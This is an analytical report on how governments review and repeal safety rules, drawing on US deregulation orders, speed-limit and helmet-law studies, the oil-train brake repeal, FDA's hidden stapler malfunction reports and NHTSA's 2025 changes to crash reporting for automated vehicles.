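In January 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to identify two existing rules for repeal for every new one, and to keep the cost of new rules within an annual limit. This is a regulatory budget, which makes an agency remove rules or costs before it adds new ones. The Biden administration revoked the order in 2021, but the ten-for-one order of 2025 revived the idea.

The White House reported 67 deregulatory actions and three regulatory ones in the 2017 fiscal year, or 22 to one, and 176 against 14 the following year, or 12 to one. But a new rule counted only if it was significant and imposed costs, while a deregulatory action could be of any size, including a change to guidance or a shorter reporting form. When the White House compared only significant actions in 2018, it found 57 against 14, or about four to one.

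Cary Coglianese, Natasha Sarin and Stuart Shapiro, three academics who study law and regulation, independently analysed federal regulation over the whole presidential term. In *The Deregulation Deception* (2021), they concluded that the administration had deregulated much less than it claimed. This is only mildly reassuring about safety. The administration removed fewer protections than its slogans implied, but the official totals could include cuts to crash or injury reports.

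The order's two limits also gave agencies different incentives. If an agency only has to find two rules to delete, the easiest choice is obsolete text, which can be removed without harm. But deleting a rule that nobody follows saves almost nothing, so an agency that needs more savings to meet the cost limit must look at rules that still make companies spend money, and many of those are protective.

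Aldy had described the underlying fault in 2014, more than two years before the order. Suppose an old rule costs companies $100 million a year and prevents $300 million of harm, and a proposed rule would have the same costs and benefits. A government weighing both costs and benefits would keep the old rule and add the new one, for a net gain of $400 million a year. Under a strict budget, the agency has to drop the old rule to make room, which halves the gain. That loss does not appear in the budget, which includes only what companies spend.

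Supporters reply that agencies never review their rules seriously unless forced to. The Obama record gives them some support, and Brookings noted that it fell far short of a two-for-one standard. A budget could work tolerably well if agencies had many costly rules with few benefits and enough evidence to identify them.

When evidence is missing, governments can rely on complaints to decide which rules to review, including safety rules. Transportation staff told Bennear and Wiener that, after the two-for-one order, the department asked every industry it regulates which rules to relax or remove. Trucking companies named the limits on drivers' working hours, which exist to keep tired drivers off the road. In response, the department reviewed the fairly new rule ahead of its ten-year schedule, and in 2020 it loosened some of the limits.

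The Department of Health and Human Services went further on the last full day of Trump's first term, issuing a rule under which most of its roughly 18,000 regulations would expire unless officials reviewed them in time. The department estimated that it would need about 3,600 assessments, most within five or six years. Bennear and Wiener thought the incentive might be too strong, since rules that people rely on could lapse all at once. Opponents sued, and the Biden administration delayed the rule and then withdrew it. If the rule had taken effect, a protection could have expired because an overworked office missed the deadline, without anyone deciding that it was unnecessary.

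### Britain's Red Tape Challenge

Britain tried a public version of the same exercise in 2011. The government put thousands of regulations on a website, grouped by theme, and asked people which ones to scrap. Ministers said burdensome rules would go unless departments could justify keeping them. In January 2014 Prime Minister David Cameron announced that the government had identified more than 3,000 regulations to scrap or amend, saving businesses over £850 million a year.

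The figure of 3,000 combines deletions with amendments, and obsolete rules with ones still in use. The environment department gave a breakdown of its own share in 2012, when it announced its plans for 255 regulations. It would remove 53, about a fifth, all of which it called obsolete. It would improve 132, mainly by simplifying or merging them, and keep the other 70 as they were.

The one-fifth share of obsolete regulations may not hold for all 3,000, because other departments had different rulebooks. The 132 "improvements" matter more than the 53 deletions. Merging two regulations can keep every duty or drop one, and a reader has to compare the old and new texts to know which.

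The website seems to have had little influence. Martin Lodge and Kai Wegrich found in *Crowdsourcing and Regulatory Reviews* (2015) that neither the tone of the comments nor the majority view made much difference to what the government did. Officials inside the departments shaped the outcome. The OSTP review may well work similarly, since NHTSA and other agencies had begun cutting rules before the public commented.

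### Knowing which rules work

Reviewers can drop the right rules only if they know what each rule achieves, and very few try to find out. Among the more than 1,300 reviews in its 2007 audit, GAO found only two that focused on checking an agency's original estimates of costs and benefits. Its sampling suggested that agencies more often examined how well they were carrying out a rule than whether the rule worked.

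Agencies differ greatly in their ability to do better. In 2013 the economist Randall Lutter compared NHTSA's reviews with EPA's. According to Aldy, Lutter found NHTSA's to be of much higher quality and thought that much of what EPA called retrospective review was business as usual. Aldy defends EPA on the grounds that its usual business includes updating standards on a schedule, which involves some look at past results. He agrees that NHTSA has better data for measuring the effects of its rules.

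The brake light in the rear window shows how NHTSA does this. The agency required the lamp on new cars from the 1986 model year, after trials in which it prevented a large share of rear-end crashes. NHTSA's researchers later compared police reports from eight states on cars built just before and just after the requirement. They used other kinds of crash as a control, because a brake light should not affect those. In 1987 the lamp cut rear-end crashes by about 8.5%, but the effect settled at 4.3% as drivers grew used to it, far less than the trials had suggested. The lamp cost so little that it was still clearly worth having, and NHTSA kept the requirement.

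Without that study, a carmaker could have argued, correctly, that the lamp added cost and that its novelty had worn off. A review based on complaints would have had no other evidence to consider.

EPA seldom has such a clean comparison. People exposed to a pollutant may fall ill decades later, possibly from several causes at once, and no record comparable to a police report shows which regulation applied to them. Agencies have no data from before many old rules took effect. EPA's water office told GAO that it could legally demand data from companies, but that getting approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act took longer than its annual review schedule allowed. The Act therefore made it harder to find out which rules should be removed.

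Agencies also have a reason not to collect the data. Bennear and Wiener point out that a reporting requirement counts as a cost of a new rule, so an agency that wants its proposal to look cheap may leave it out. Aldy checked executive agencies' costs and benefits for 49 major rules in the 2013 and 2014 reports to Congress and found that none of the rules included a plan for later review. If someone complains about such a rule ten years later, the company will probably know what it has spent, but the agency may know little about the benefits.

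NHTSA's advantage may not carry over to automated driving. Its method depends on knowing which cars had a feature and on police reports that record the crash. Software can change overnight in cars already on the road, and an officer at the scene may not know whether the system was driving. The agency needs company reports to fill these gaps.

### What a short list of repeals leaves out

The record gives some support to the view that reviews are harmless, because few of them seem to end with the repeal of an important safety rule. Mandated reviews mostly change nothing, formal programmes account for a small part of rulemaking, and the one British department that explained its deletions said the deleted rules were all obsolete. Nothing in the counts suggests that governments use reviews to repeal safety law wholesale.

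The inference still fails, partly because a count gives every rule the same weight. Transportation officials told GAO that reviewing a single sentence requiring air bags in all cars could take far more work than reviewing 131 minor regulations. Rules also differ in how much harm their removal would do. If a review deleted 131 obsolete regulations and an air-bag rule that was still needed, more than 99% of its deletions would be harmless, but the review would still do great harm.

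Counts of removed rules also miss delays, which can leave workers without protection even though no rule disappears. OSHA often postponed its own standards by issuing a "stay", which suspends a requirement while leaving it on the books. About a fifth of the OSHA revisions that Wagner and colleagues studied were stays. Across the programmes they compared, agencies issued 24 of 27 stays without a formal round of public comment. In Britain, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, into a fire that killed 72 people in 2017, found that the government's zeal for deregulation had led officials to delay or ignore matters of life and death. A count of scrapped regulations would not include those failures.

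An agency can also cut back a rule without repealing it. Wagner and colleagues describe how EPA exempted a whole group of smaller users of cleaning solvents from a federal permit programme without first asking for comments. EPA also revised a chemical-testing rule five times in six years, again without formal comment. Each revision looked minor, but the researchers judged their combined effect significant. The equivalent for AI would be a narrower definition of a medical device or a string of exemptions for driverless cars.

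Weaker reporting is the hardest loss to see in a count, because it also reduces the evidence needed to check for harm. When NHTSA stopped requiring a crash report whenever a Level 2 car was towed, the order that required crash reports stayed in force, so a count of repeals would miss the change.

Counts can also overstate lost protection. NHTSA published 14 final rules in one day in June 2026, but counting all 14 as lost protection would be wrong, because some dealt with phase-in reports that had already expired. To avoid this error, someone would have to read each change and decide whether it affected a protective rule, a safety report or only paperwork. This is feasible, since Aldy reviewed 37 projects for one part of one report. For the AI review, OSTP would first have to publish the list of changes.

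## What happened where protective rules were relaxed

Researchers can tell whether relaxing a rule caused harm only if some places relaxed it while others kept it, and both kept reliable counts of deaths or injuries. US speed limits and motorcycle helmet laws meet those conditions unusually well, and deaths rose after lawmakers relaxed each of them.

These repeals are unusual. The counts suggest that governments seldom drop rules this important, and researchers tend to study repeals they expect to matter. Neither change came out of a barrier review. Congress ended the national speed limit because drivers disliked it, and state legislatures repealed the helmet laws. The studies therefore help show what is at stake when a working protective rule is removed, but not how often that happens.

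### The national speed limit

Congress imposed a national 55 mph speed limit in 1974 to save fuel during the oil embargo. Road deaths fell sharply that year, and a National Research Council committee later estimated that the limit had prevented 3,000 to 5,000 deaths in that year. A reviewer who asked only whether the limit still served its original purpose would have missed its main benefit.

In 1987 Congress let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates to 65 mph, and in December 1995 it gave them back full control of speed limits. Within a year, 13 states had raised the limit on rural interstates to 70 mph and ten had raised it to 75. Researchers could compare states because they raised their limits at different times and by different amounts.

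In *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, Farmer (2019) estimated how raising limits affected road deaths in the United States from 1993 to 2017. Farmer worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers. The model used each state's deaths per mile travelled and accounted for the long-term trend, unemployment, the share of young drivers and seat belt use. For each 5 mph added to a state's highest limit, the death rate was 8.5% higher on interstates and freeways (margin of error 5.5% to 11.5%) and 2.8% higher on other roads (0.9% to 4.7%). Over the 25 years, that comes to an estimated 36,760 extra deaths, or 3.8% of the total.

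Nearly two thirds of those deaths come from the smaller and less certain effect on other roads, so the total could be much lower or higher. Farmer also lacked consistent data on road improvements, safety campaigns and changes in state driving laws. But Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009), in *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit*, reached a similar estimate with a different model. They attributed 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005 to higher limits, with a range of 8,739 to 16,352. Farmer's yearly figures for the same period add up to about 15,700, within that range. The two studies cover many of the same deaths, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate experiments would provide, but it does make it less likely that the result comes from the choice of model.

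Farmer calculates that driving at 70 mph instead of 65 saves drivers at most 6.6 minutes per 100 miles, and usually less because of traffic and weather. In response to Friedman and colleagues, *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* points out that 77% of deaths in 2008 occurred at 55 mph or below, and that a lower limit lengthens trips and takes up police effort. The paper disputes how much priority lower limits should get, but accepts that faster driving kills people.

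### The 1987 change, which may have saved lives

The strongest evidence that relaxing a safety rule can help comes from the same speed limit. Most studies of the 1987 change looked only at the roads where limits rose, and several found 15% to 22% more deaths or fatal crashes there. Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, thought it was a mistake to look only at those roads.

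The federal government could cut a state's highway money if too many of its drivers broke the 55 mph limit, so police had a reason to concentrate on interstates, where they could catch the most speeders, even though these were already the safest roads. Rural interstates took 29% of patrol hours but had only 9% of the deaths. Once federal pressure eased, police could pursue drunk drivers or inspect trucks instead. Faster interstates might also draw drivers off more dangerous country roads.

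Lave and Elias therefore compared deaths per mile across whole states. Between 1986 and 1988 the rate fell by 6.15% in states that raised their limit to 65 mph and by 2.62% in states that stayed at 55. After adjusting for the general decline, they estimated that the higher limit had cut the death rate by about 3.6%. Their other methods gave estimates of 3.4% to 5.1%. In the states that raised the limit, rural interstate traffic also grew 1.73 times as fast as all traffic, as the theory predicts.

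This result is plausible but weakly supported. The roughly ten states that kept the old limit didn't do so at random, so other differences between them and the rest could have produced the gap. Researchers at the insurance institute also objected that rural interstates account for so few deaths that a real increase there would not show up in a statewide figure. Later studies of the 1995 repeal found increases. Farmer found higher death rates on other roads as well as interstates, and Friedman and colleagues found a 3.2% increase in deaths across all roads.

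The two findings can both be right. In 1987 Congress relaxed the speed limit only on the safest roads and eased a wasteful enforcement target, while the 1995 repeal let limits rise almost everywhere. If both are right, the safety gain came from freeing the police to do more useful work. An agency could make a similar gain by dropping a requirement that ties up its inspectors, provided it moves them to more dangerous problems.

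### Helmet laws

In 1967 the federal government began using highway money to push states into requiring motorcycle helmets, and by 1975, 48 states had laws covering all riders. Many states have since repealed these laws or limited them to young riders, including Florida in 2000, Pennsylvania in 2003 and Michigan in 2012. *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries* cites studies that found more deaths and hospital admissions in all three states afterwards.

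The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. According to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*, the state had 134 motorcycle deaths in 2002 and 205 in 2005, a rise of 53%. These are raw counts, and the rise cannot all be due to riders going without helmets. NHTSA estimated that a helmet cuts a rider's chance of dying in a crash by 37%. If every rider had worn one before the repeal and nobody did afterwards, deaths would have risen by about 59%. If half had stopped wearing one, the rise would have been about 29%. Motorcycle deaths were also rising nationally in those years, so the repeal probably caused only part of Pennsylvania's increase. That part may include deaths among people who took up riding because they no longer had to wear a helmet.

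Researchers can check each step from a change in helmet law to helmet use to deaths. *Federally mandating motorcycle helmets in the United States* reports that helmet use drops substantially when a state repeals its law and rises when a state adopts one, and that motorcycle deaths in California fell by 37.5% after the state began requiring helmets for everyone. The Community Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel of public health experts, found strong evidence in its *Recommendation Regarding Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws* (2014) that such laws reduce deaths and injuries.

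Louisiana repealed its motorcycle helmet law in 1999 and brought it back in 2004. Deaths rose after the repeal, and the death rate did not return to its old level after the law was restored. The national rise in motorcycle deaths may explain that, or some riders may have kept habits they formed while the law was repealed. Either way, a government that plans to relax a rule and restore it if things go badly shouldn't assume that restoring it will undo the damage.

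### Keeping the rule and checking less

Agencies can also weaken a protective rule by not enforcing it. The effect is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or complaint, so inspected firms may look more dangerous than others even if inspections work. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate for reasons like this.

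California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random, which let researchers avoid the problem. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a committee of the House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

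The written safety standards were the same for both groups, so the difference came from inspections. This is good evidence that enforcement matters, but it doesn't measure what would happen if California repealed a standard. A firm that has already bought a machine guard may well leave it in place for years after the rule is repealed.

Mexico City provides similar but weaker evidence. In 2015 the city lowered speed limits, raised fines and installed automatic enforcement, and road deaths fell. In 2019 it replaced the fines with penalty points and community service, among other changes. *Evaluation of road safety policies and their enforcement in Mexico City, 2015–2019* found that collisions causing injury or death became more frequent afterwards. The study followed one city over time, so something else that changed in 2019 could be responsible.

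### The oil-train brakes

The repeal that most resembles a barrier review involved a new safety rule for brakes on oil trains. Industry lobbied against the rule, Congress ordered a review, and the agency repealed the rule because it cost too much.

On a conventional freight train, the air brakes apply one car after another, starting from the front. Electronically controlled pneumatic (ECP) brakes use an electronic signal to apply on every car at once, which can shorten the stop and leave fewer cars in a pile-up. In 2007 two railroads, BNSF and Norfolk Southern, asked for permission to try ECP brakes. The Federal Railroad Administration relaxed its older inspection rules for trains with these brakes the following year, so railroads could use them long before anyone required them.

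In 2013 an unattended oil train ran away and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Two years later the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates dangerous cargo in the United States, issued rules under which trains with at least 70 loaded tank cars of flammable liquid, such as crude oil or ethanol, would have to have electronically controlled pneumatic (ECP) brakes to travel faster than 30 mph. The deadline was January 2021 if any car held the most dangerous class of liquid, and May 2023 for other trains.

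In December 2015, President Obama signed a law that made the brake requirement depend on further testing and a new cost-benefit analysis. If the benefits did not exceed the costs, the department had to repeal the requirement. PHMSA (2018) published the result when it repealed the requirement. The figures below cover two of its three forecasts of oil traffic over 20 years, with future costs and benefits discounted at 7% a year.

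| Millions of dollars | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of brakes and training | 375.6 | 491.7 |
| Savings to railroads (fuel, wheels, fewer inspections) | 82.9 | 119.8 |
| Damage avoided in derailments | 48.2 | 78.2 |
| Net loss from keeping the rule | 244.6 | 293.8 |

PHMSA forecast that repealing the brake requirement would "modestly reduce future safety performance" and put the loss at about $4.5 million to $7.4 million a year. It accepted this loss because it thought keeping the requirement would cost too much.

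Three months after the repeal, the Associated Press found that the department's economists had not counted the most common kind of derailment, in which burning fuel destroys property without killing large numbers of people (Claims Journal, 2018). Including the omitted benefits, worth $48 million to $117 million, cut the rule's net cost to as little as $63 million in one scenario. The department admitted the mistake but let the repeal stand, saying that costs still exceeded benefits in every scenario. An adviser to Washington's governor replied that the analysis might also be missing benefits such as fewer runaway trains.

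Much of the original case for the rule had weakened. Under Obama, the department had expected the brakes to save $470 million to $1.1 billion. But oil traffic by rail fell from about 540,000 tank cars in 2014 to about 210,000 in 2017. Fewer oil trains would mean fewer derailments to prevent, so the department had good reason to revisit its forecast.

The engineering evidence was poor on both sides. A committee of the Transportation Research Board (TRB), part of the US National Academies, checked the government's tests. TRB's *A Review of the Department of Transportation's Plan* (2017) reports that the committee found the department's attempts to validate its computer models "incomplete and unconvincing" and could not say conclusively how ECP brakes compare with others in an emergency. PHMSA nevertheless wrote that the tests continued to show ECP brakes were more effective. The repeal went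 ahead before anyone had established how well the brakes work. With no trains required to use them, railroads had less reason to collect the operating data that could answer that question.

### Blaming the repeal for East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, Ohio. Commentators soon blamed the Trump administration for repealing the brake rule. Environmental groups led by Earthjustice (2023) appealed the repeal to the agency that month.

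The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not make rules, rejected the link. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the rule would not have applied to this train even if it had taken full effect. It was a mixed freight train with three cars of flammable liquid, and the rule applied only to trains with at least 70. Swann (2023), in *Obama-era safety rule for high-hazard cargo trains was repealed under Trump*, adds that the rule did not count vinyl chloride, the chemical that caused most alarm, because it is in a different class. For most of the trains the rule did cover, the deadline was still three months away.

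The cause of the accident also counts against the claim. A wheel bearing on the 23rd car overheated and failed. FactCheck.org's *NTSB Chair Contradicts Posts That Wrongly Claim Trump to Blame* (2023) quotes Homendy as saying that the train would still have derailed and burned with ECP brakes.

It is less clear whether better brakes would have made the accident less severe. Steven Ditmeyer, a former senior official at the Federal Railroad Administration, said they would have. Homendy replied that emergency crews would still have had to vent and burn the five tank cars of vinyl chloride. The NTSB concluded in 2024 that the burn had been unnecessary, which weakens her argument. But even if better brakes would have helped, the repeal would not be to blame, since the rule would not have put ECP brakes on this train.

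Fact-checkers could still reach different verdicts because they were checking different claims. Swann gave a "Mostly True" rating to a post saying that Obama had imposed stricter rules on trains carrying toxins and that Trump had repealed them. The post included a picture of the wreck but did not explicitly say that the repeal had caused the accident. FactCheck.org examined claims that it had.

Anyone who blames a repeal for a disaster needs to show that the rule covered the vehicle or product involved, that it would have been in force that day, and that complying would have changed the outcome. The East Palestine claim fails the first test because the repeal affects long oil and ethanol trains, and this wasn't one. For the same reason, the derailment doesn't show that the repeal was harmless. Homendy herself said that ECP brakes would probably improve safety. If a train of 100 oil cars derails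 at 45 mph, it will be fair to ask whether the repeal made the accident worse, and investigators will have to estimate how many cars the brakes would have kept on the track.

### Why AI will be harder to measure

Speed limits suit this kind of research very well, partly because their effect has a simple physical cause. The United States has 30,000 to 40,000 road deaths a year, which police record whatever the speed limit is, and estimates of miles driven are available. States changed their limits in different years and by measurable amounts, so researchers can study the effect of each extra 5 mph.

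Whether a study can detect a rise in deaths depends mostly on how many deaths it counts. Random variation in a count of deaths is roughly the square root of the count. To tell an 8.5% increase from chance, a simple before-and-after comparison needs about 1,100 deaths in the earlier period and slightly more in the later one, and it will still miss the effect about half the time. American interstates and freeways had 6,244 deaths in 1993 alone. Lave and Elias use the example of a stretch of road with ten deaths a year, where detecting the increase would take more than a century of records on each side of the change. A doubling is much easier to detect and would need only about a dozen deaths beforehand.

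Even a city can have too few casualties to show whether a new speed limit made a difference. Belfast cut its speed limit to 20 mph on some central streets, and *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention* found 22% fewer casualties there after three years. That drop is far larger than the effects Farmer measured, but it could still have been due to chance. Average speed also changed by less than 1 mph, so drivers may have largely ignored the new signs.

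The effect of repealing the oil train brake rule is even harder to measure. Serious derailments are rare and each one is different, and the rule was repealed before its first deadline, so there is no period with the rule in force to use as a comparison. An outcome study will probably never settle whether the repeal was a mistake. For rules like this one, the best available evidence is an engineering test or a forecast, and the Associated Press story shows why someone outside the agency needs to be able to check the calculations.

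AI products combine several of these difficulties. A driverless fleet has to cover a very long distance before its death rate can be estimated with any precision, so early figures can rule out a large loss of safety but not a modest one. If crashes fall in the year after an agency waives a rule, the cause could be the waiver, a software update, or the company's decision to move to easier streets. In medicine, a missed tumour looks the same in the patient's record whether a doctor or a program missed it, and regulators usually don't know how many patients a program has been used on.

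Repealing a helmet law also leaves the same riders on the same roads with less protection, whereas removing a rule that blocks an AI product changes who or what does the work. The speed-limit studies can't predict whether that change makes people safer. Two lessons still apply to AI. People and firms respond when a binding rule is removed, and a small increase in risk across a whole country can kill thousands of people before it is obvious to anyone locally.

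Agencies could make the effects of relaxing a rule easier to measure by waiving it for some companies or regions first, which would leave the others as a comparison group. States did this by accident with speed limits. Random selection would be better, and California's inspectors used it in their routine work. Agencies can also track measures that change sooner than deaths, such as helmet use after a repeal. For driverless cars, examples might be hard braking or running red lights, and for diagnostic software, how often doctors overrule it. These measures are useful only if someone has shown that they correlate with real injuries and if companies still have to hand over the data.

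## Cutting crash and malfunction reports to reduce paperwork

Safety reports are easy for a review to cut, because officials can estimate the hours companies spend on them but not the number of defects that a missing report would have exposed. Two American agencies have reduced this reporting to save time, FDA starting in the 1990s and NHTSA in 2025. FDA's cut hid a serious problem with a surgical tool from the surgeons who used it. NHTSA's cut is smaller and mostly reasonable, but it removed a useful kind of report on driver assistance, and eliminating those reports saved little time.

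### How a report becomes a recall

A single crash report seldom proves anything, but it becomes useful when read alongside others. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, the Standing General Order, requires the driverless-car developer Avride to report crashes of the cars it runs in Dallas and Austin with a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA expects its analysts to spend about 15 minutes on three quarters of the reports they receive and an average of two hours on the rest, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

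On May 6, 2026, the agency's defects office opened an investigation into Avride. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), cites crash reports filed under the order as the reason. The investigation covers 16 crashes, which caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. Few would have looked alarming alone, but investigators watched video of each one and saw the cars repeatedly changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead, and hitting stationary objects that stuck out into the lane.

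In June, NHTSA sent Avride detailed questions. The company re-examined the crashes as a group, along with its records of near misses and times when the automated system disengaged. On August 19, it recalled the software in all 223 of its vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026).

The recall prevented less than it might seem, because Avride had finished installing its main fix on April 27, nine days before the investigation opened. The reports clearly led a regulator to check the company's work and created a public record of the defect. Avride also began installing an extra collision warning for its operators in the summer, possibly because of the investigation.

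If companies stop reporting a tenth of their crashes, and the missing crashes are spread evenly across all defects, NHTSA will need about 11% more time to see any given number of similar cases, which is tolerable. But the missing crashes are unlikely to be spread evenly. A fault that makes cars drift slowly off the road, for example, might wreck a lot of wheels without setting off air bags or sending anyone to hospital. If companies have stopped reporting that kind of crash, NHTSA may not see the fault until it kills someone.

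Reports can also lead to a new rule when a problem affects a whole class of products. This eventually happened with surgical staplers, after years in which outsiders could not read most of the malfunction reports FDA collected.

### FDA's hidden malfunction reports

A device manufacturer normally has 30 days to tell FDA about a death or serious injury that its product may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. FDA publishes these reports in a searchable database called MAUDE.

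In 1997 FDA began letting makers of certain devices apply to use Alternative Summary Reporting. Companies in the program could send a periodic spreadsheet with a line of codes for each event instead of a full report on each one, though they still had to report deaths individually. FDA reasoned that the problems were already well understood, so reading thousands of near-identical accounts took staff away from spotting new dangers. The spreadsheets went into an internal database that the public could not search.

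The reasoning was sensible for some products. Dental implants, which sometimes fail to fuse with the bone, accounted for about two million of the summarised events. FDA would not have learned much from two million separate reports of a known complication.

But surgeons use surgical staplers to cut and seal tissue inside the body, and a misfire can cause heavy bleeding or leave a wound open. In 2016 companies filed 84 reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions in MAUDE, the public database, while nearly 10,000 malfunctions went into the hidden one. A surgeon who searched MAUDE that year would have seen less than 1% of the total.

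The journalist Christina Jewett exposed the system in March 2019 in an investigation for Kaiser Health News, a non-profit newsroom. She found that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents to the internal database since 2016. One surgeon had searched the public database after a stapler jammed during an operation and found little to explain it. He and his colleagues then surveyed other surgeons, most of whom had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

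FDA wrote to doctors about staplers that same week. It had counted more than 41,000 individual reports between January 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths, over 9,000 serious injuries and over 32,000 malfunctions. A later FDA count included the summaries and ran to the end of 2018. Reported malfunctions tripled to 98,404, while deaths rose only to 412 and serious injuries to 11,181. The extra nine months explain some of the increase, but most of the additional malfunctions must have come from the summaries.

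Nobody has shown how many patients would have been spared if the reports had been public. FDA already had the spreadsheets, so its slowness was part of the failure. But the spreadsheets gave it less detail than full reports would have, and keeping them from the public shut out the people most likely to notice a pattern and change what they did in the operating theatre. Judging a reporting cut only by what the regulator learns can therefore understate the harm, because surgeons, hospitals and rival manufacturers use the reports too.

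FDA ended the programme in mid-2019 and published the old summaries, which covered about 5.7 million events going back to 1999. It also tightened regulation of staplers, which had been in the lowest-risk class of device. Companies can usually sell devices in that class without premarket review. In April 2019 FDA proposed moving staplers for internal use up a class, and it did so in October 2021. Their makers now need 510(k) clearance and must meet testing and labelling requirements. FDA already had the data and might have made the change without the publicity, but it had not done so in the preceding years.

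In August 2018, before the exposure, FDA started a second summary scheme, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, which is still the model for lighter reporting of device malfunctions. Companies may group similar malfunctions into one quarterly report but must report every death and serious injury individually. The summaries go into the public database with the number of events each one covers. New types of device are generally excluded for their first two years, and a company that sees a new kind of malfunction must return to individual reports for it.

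The second scheme shows that an agency can cut paperwork without hiding malfunctions. But one entry in the database may represent hundreds of malfunctions, so counting entries instead of malfunctions can make a device look much safer than it is.

### The old and new crash-reporting triggers

NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021 and amended it that August, in 2023 and in 2025. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on June 16, 2025, replacing the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). Both orders cover crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The deadlines in the table run from the day the company learns of the crash, and a monthly report is due by the 15th of the following month.

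| Crash or duty | ADS, before | ADS, now | Level 2, before | Level 2, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved, update on day 10 | 5 days if struck | 1 day if involved, update on day 10 | 5 days if struck |
| Air bag deploys | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
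| Vehicle towed, nothing worse | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | No report |
| Any other crash | Monthly | Monthly, above a threshold | No report | No report |
| Two companies share responsibility | Both report | Usually one | Both report | Usually one |
| Nothing to report | Monthly nil report | None | Monthly nil report | None |

The reporting threshold for other ADS crashes is $1,000 of expected property damage. Crashes below it must still be reported if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a law firm's guide to the changes, gives the example of another car bumping a robotaxi and causing less than $1,000 of damage and no injury or tow. The robotaxi company no longer has to report that crash.

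### Which of the cuts were only paperwork

The order contains no protective rules, so every change affected either a safety report or paperwork.

Ending the nil and duplicate reports removed little except paperwork. Without nil reports, NHTSA no longer gets a monthly statement it could use against a company that concealed a crash, but concealing a reportable crash is still an offence, with a penalty of up to $27,874 a day.

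NHTSA received duplicate reports when the firm that built the driving software and the firm that ran the car both reported the same crash. It found that the second report added little and that staff sometimes mistook it for a new crash. A second company must still report if it has materially different information.

Giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes delays safety information, but probably does little harm. NHTSA said that its follow-up often did not begin for several days, while the one-day rule made companies keep staff on call through weekends and holidays. It added that most companies contact it directly after a notable crash. However, a company with something to hide may not be candid when it does so. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then part of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise left the dragging out of its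 first reports under the order and later paid a $1.5 million penalty. The one-day deadline applied at the time and did not prevent the omission.

NHTSA also now requires companies to update a five-day report only when they get new information on certain listed points, such as the severity of injuries or the account of what happened. It no longer requires them to update monthly reports.

The $1,000 threshold removes some information about driverless cars, but NHTSA chose the exceptions well. Most of the lost reports would have covered minor damage that someone else did to the automated vehicle. The crashes in which an Avride car hit another vehicle or an object would have been reportable whatever the damage cost. But a crash in which an Avride car cut into another driver's path and was hit lightly might not have been reportable.

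The tow-away cut for Level 2 vehicles removes useful safety information. Companies have never had to report ordinary property-damage crashes in these cars, so a tow was the main sign of a serious crash in which nobody went to hospital and no air bag went off. Michael Brooks, head of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in 2025 that such crashes "could be very important in early identification" of problems. The Avride case supports his point, because nearly all of the crashes that led to that investigation injured nobody. If Level 2 cars had crashed in the same way, NHTSA would probably have heard about few of them.

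The narrower test for vulnerable road users matters for the same reason but has received much less attention. Suppose a driver-assistance system swerves around a cyclist and hits a pole, and nobody is hurt. Until June 2025, the carmaker had to report the crash within a day if someone alleged that the cyclist had influenced the driving. Now, because the cyclist was not struck, the carmaker has to report the crash only if an air bag deploys.

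NHTSA said it separated the two kinds of system because an ADS does all the driving and so needs closer oversight. That justifies asking for more from driverless cars, but it does not show that reports of crashes in which a Level 2 car was towed were useless. In its 2023 order, NHTSA wrote that finding defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur". It left that passage out in 2025, but the legal duty behind it has not changed, since it comes from the statute.

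### The hours saved

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,319. Of the 12,111-hour reduction, 5,639 hours come from categories of work that it abolished. The rest comes from narrower requirements, companies' growing experience, and better estimates of how long the work takes, so part of the reduction is a correction to the old figure. Burden figures like these need checking, because elsewhere in the same paperwork NHTSA gives the reduction as 30,220.5 hours, which is impossible if 19,208 of 31,319 remain.

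Two estimates from April 2025 give a rough idea of how much the Level 2 tow-away cut contributed. NHTSA told the Associated Press that 8% of all reported crashes were Level 2 cases reported only because a vehicle was towed (Carrier Management, 2025). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, counted 240 such cases among Tesla's 2,030 reports, or 12%, according to the news article *Tesla won't have to report as many Level 2 crashes*.

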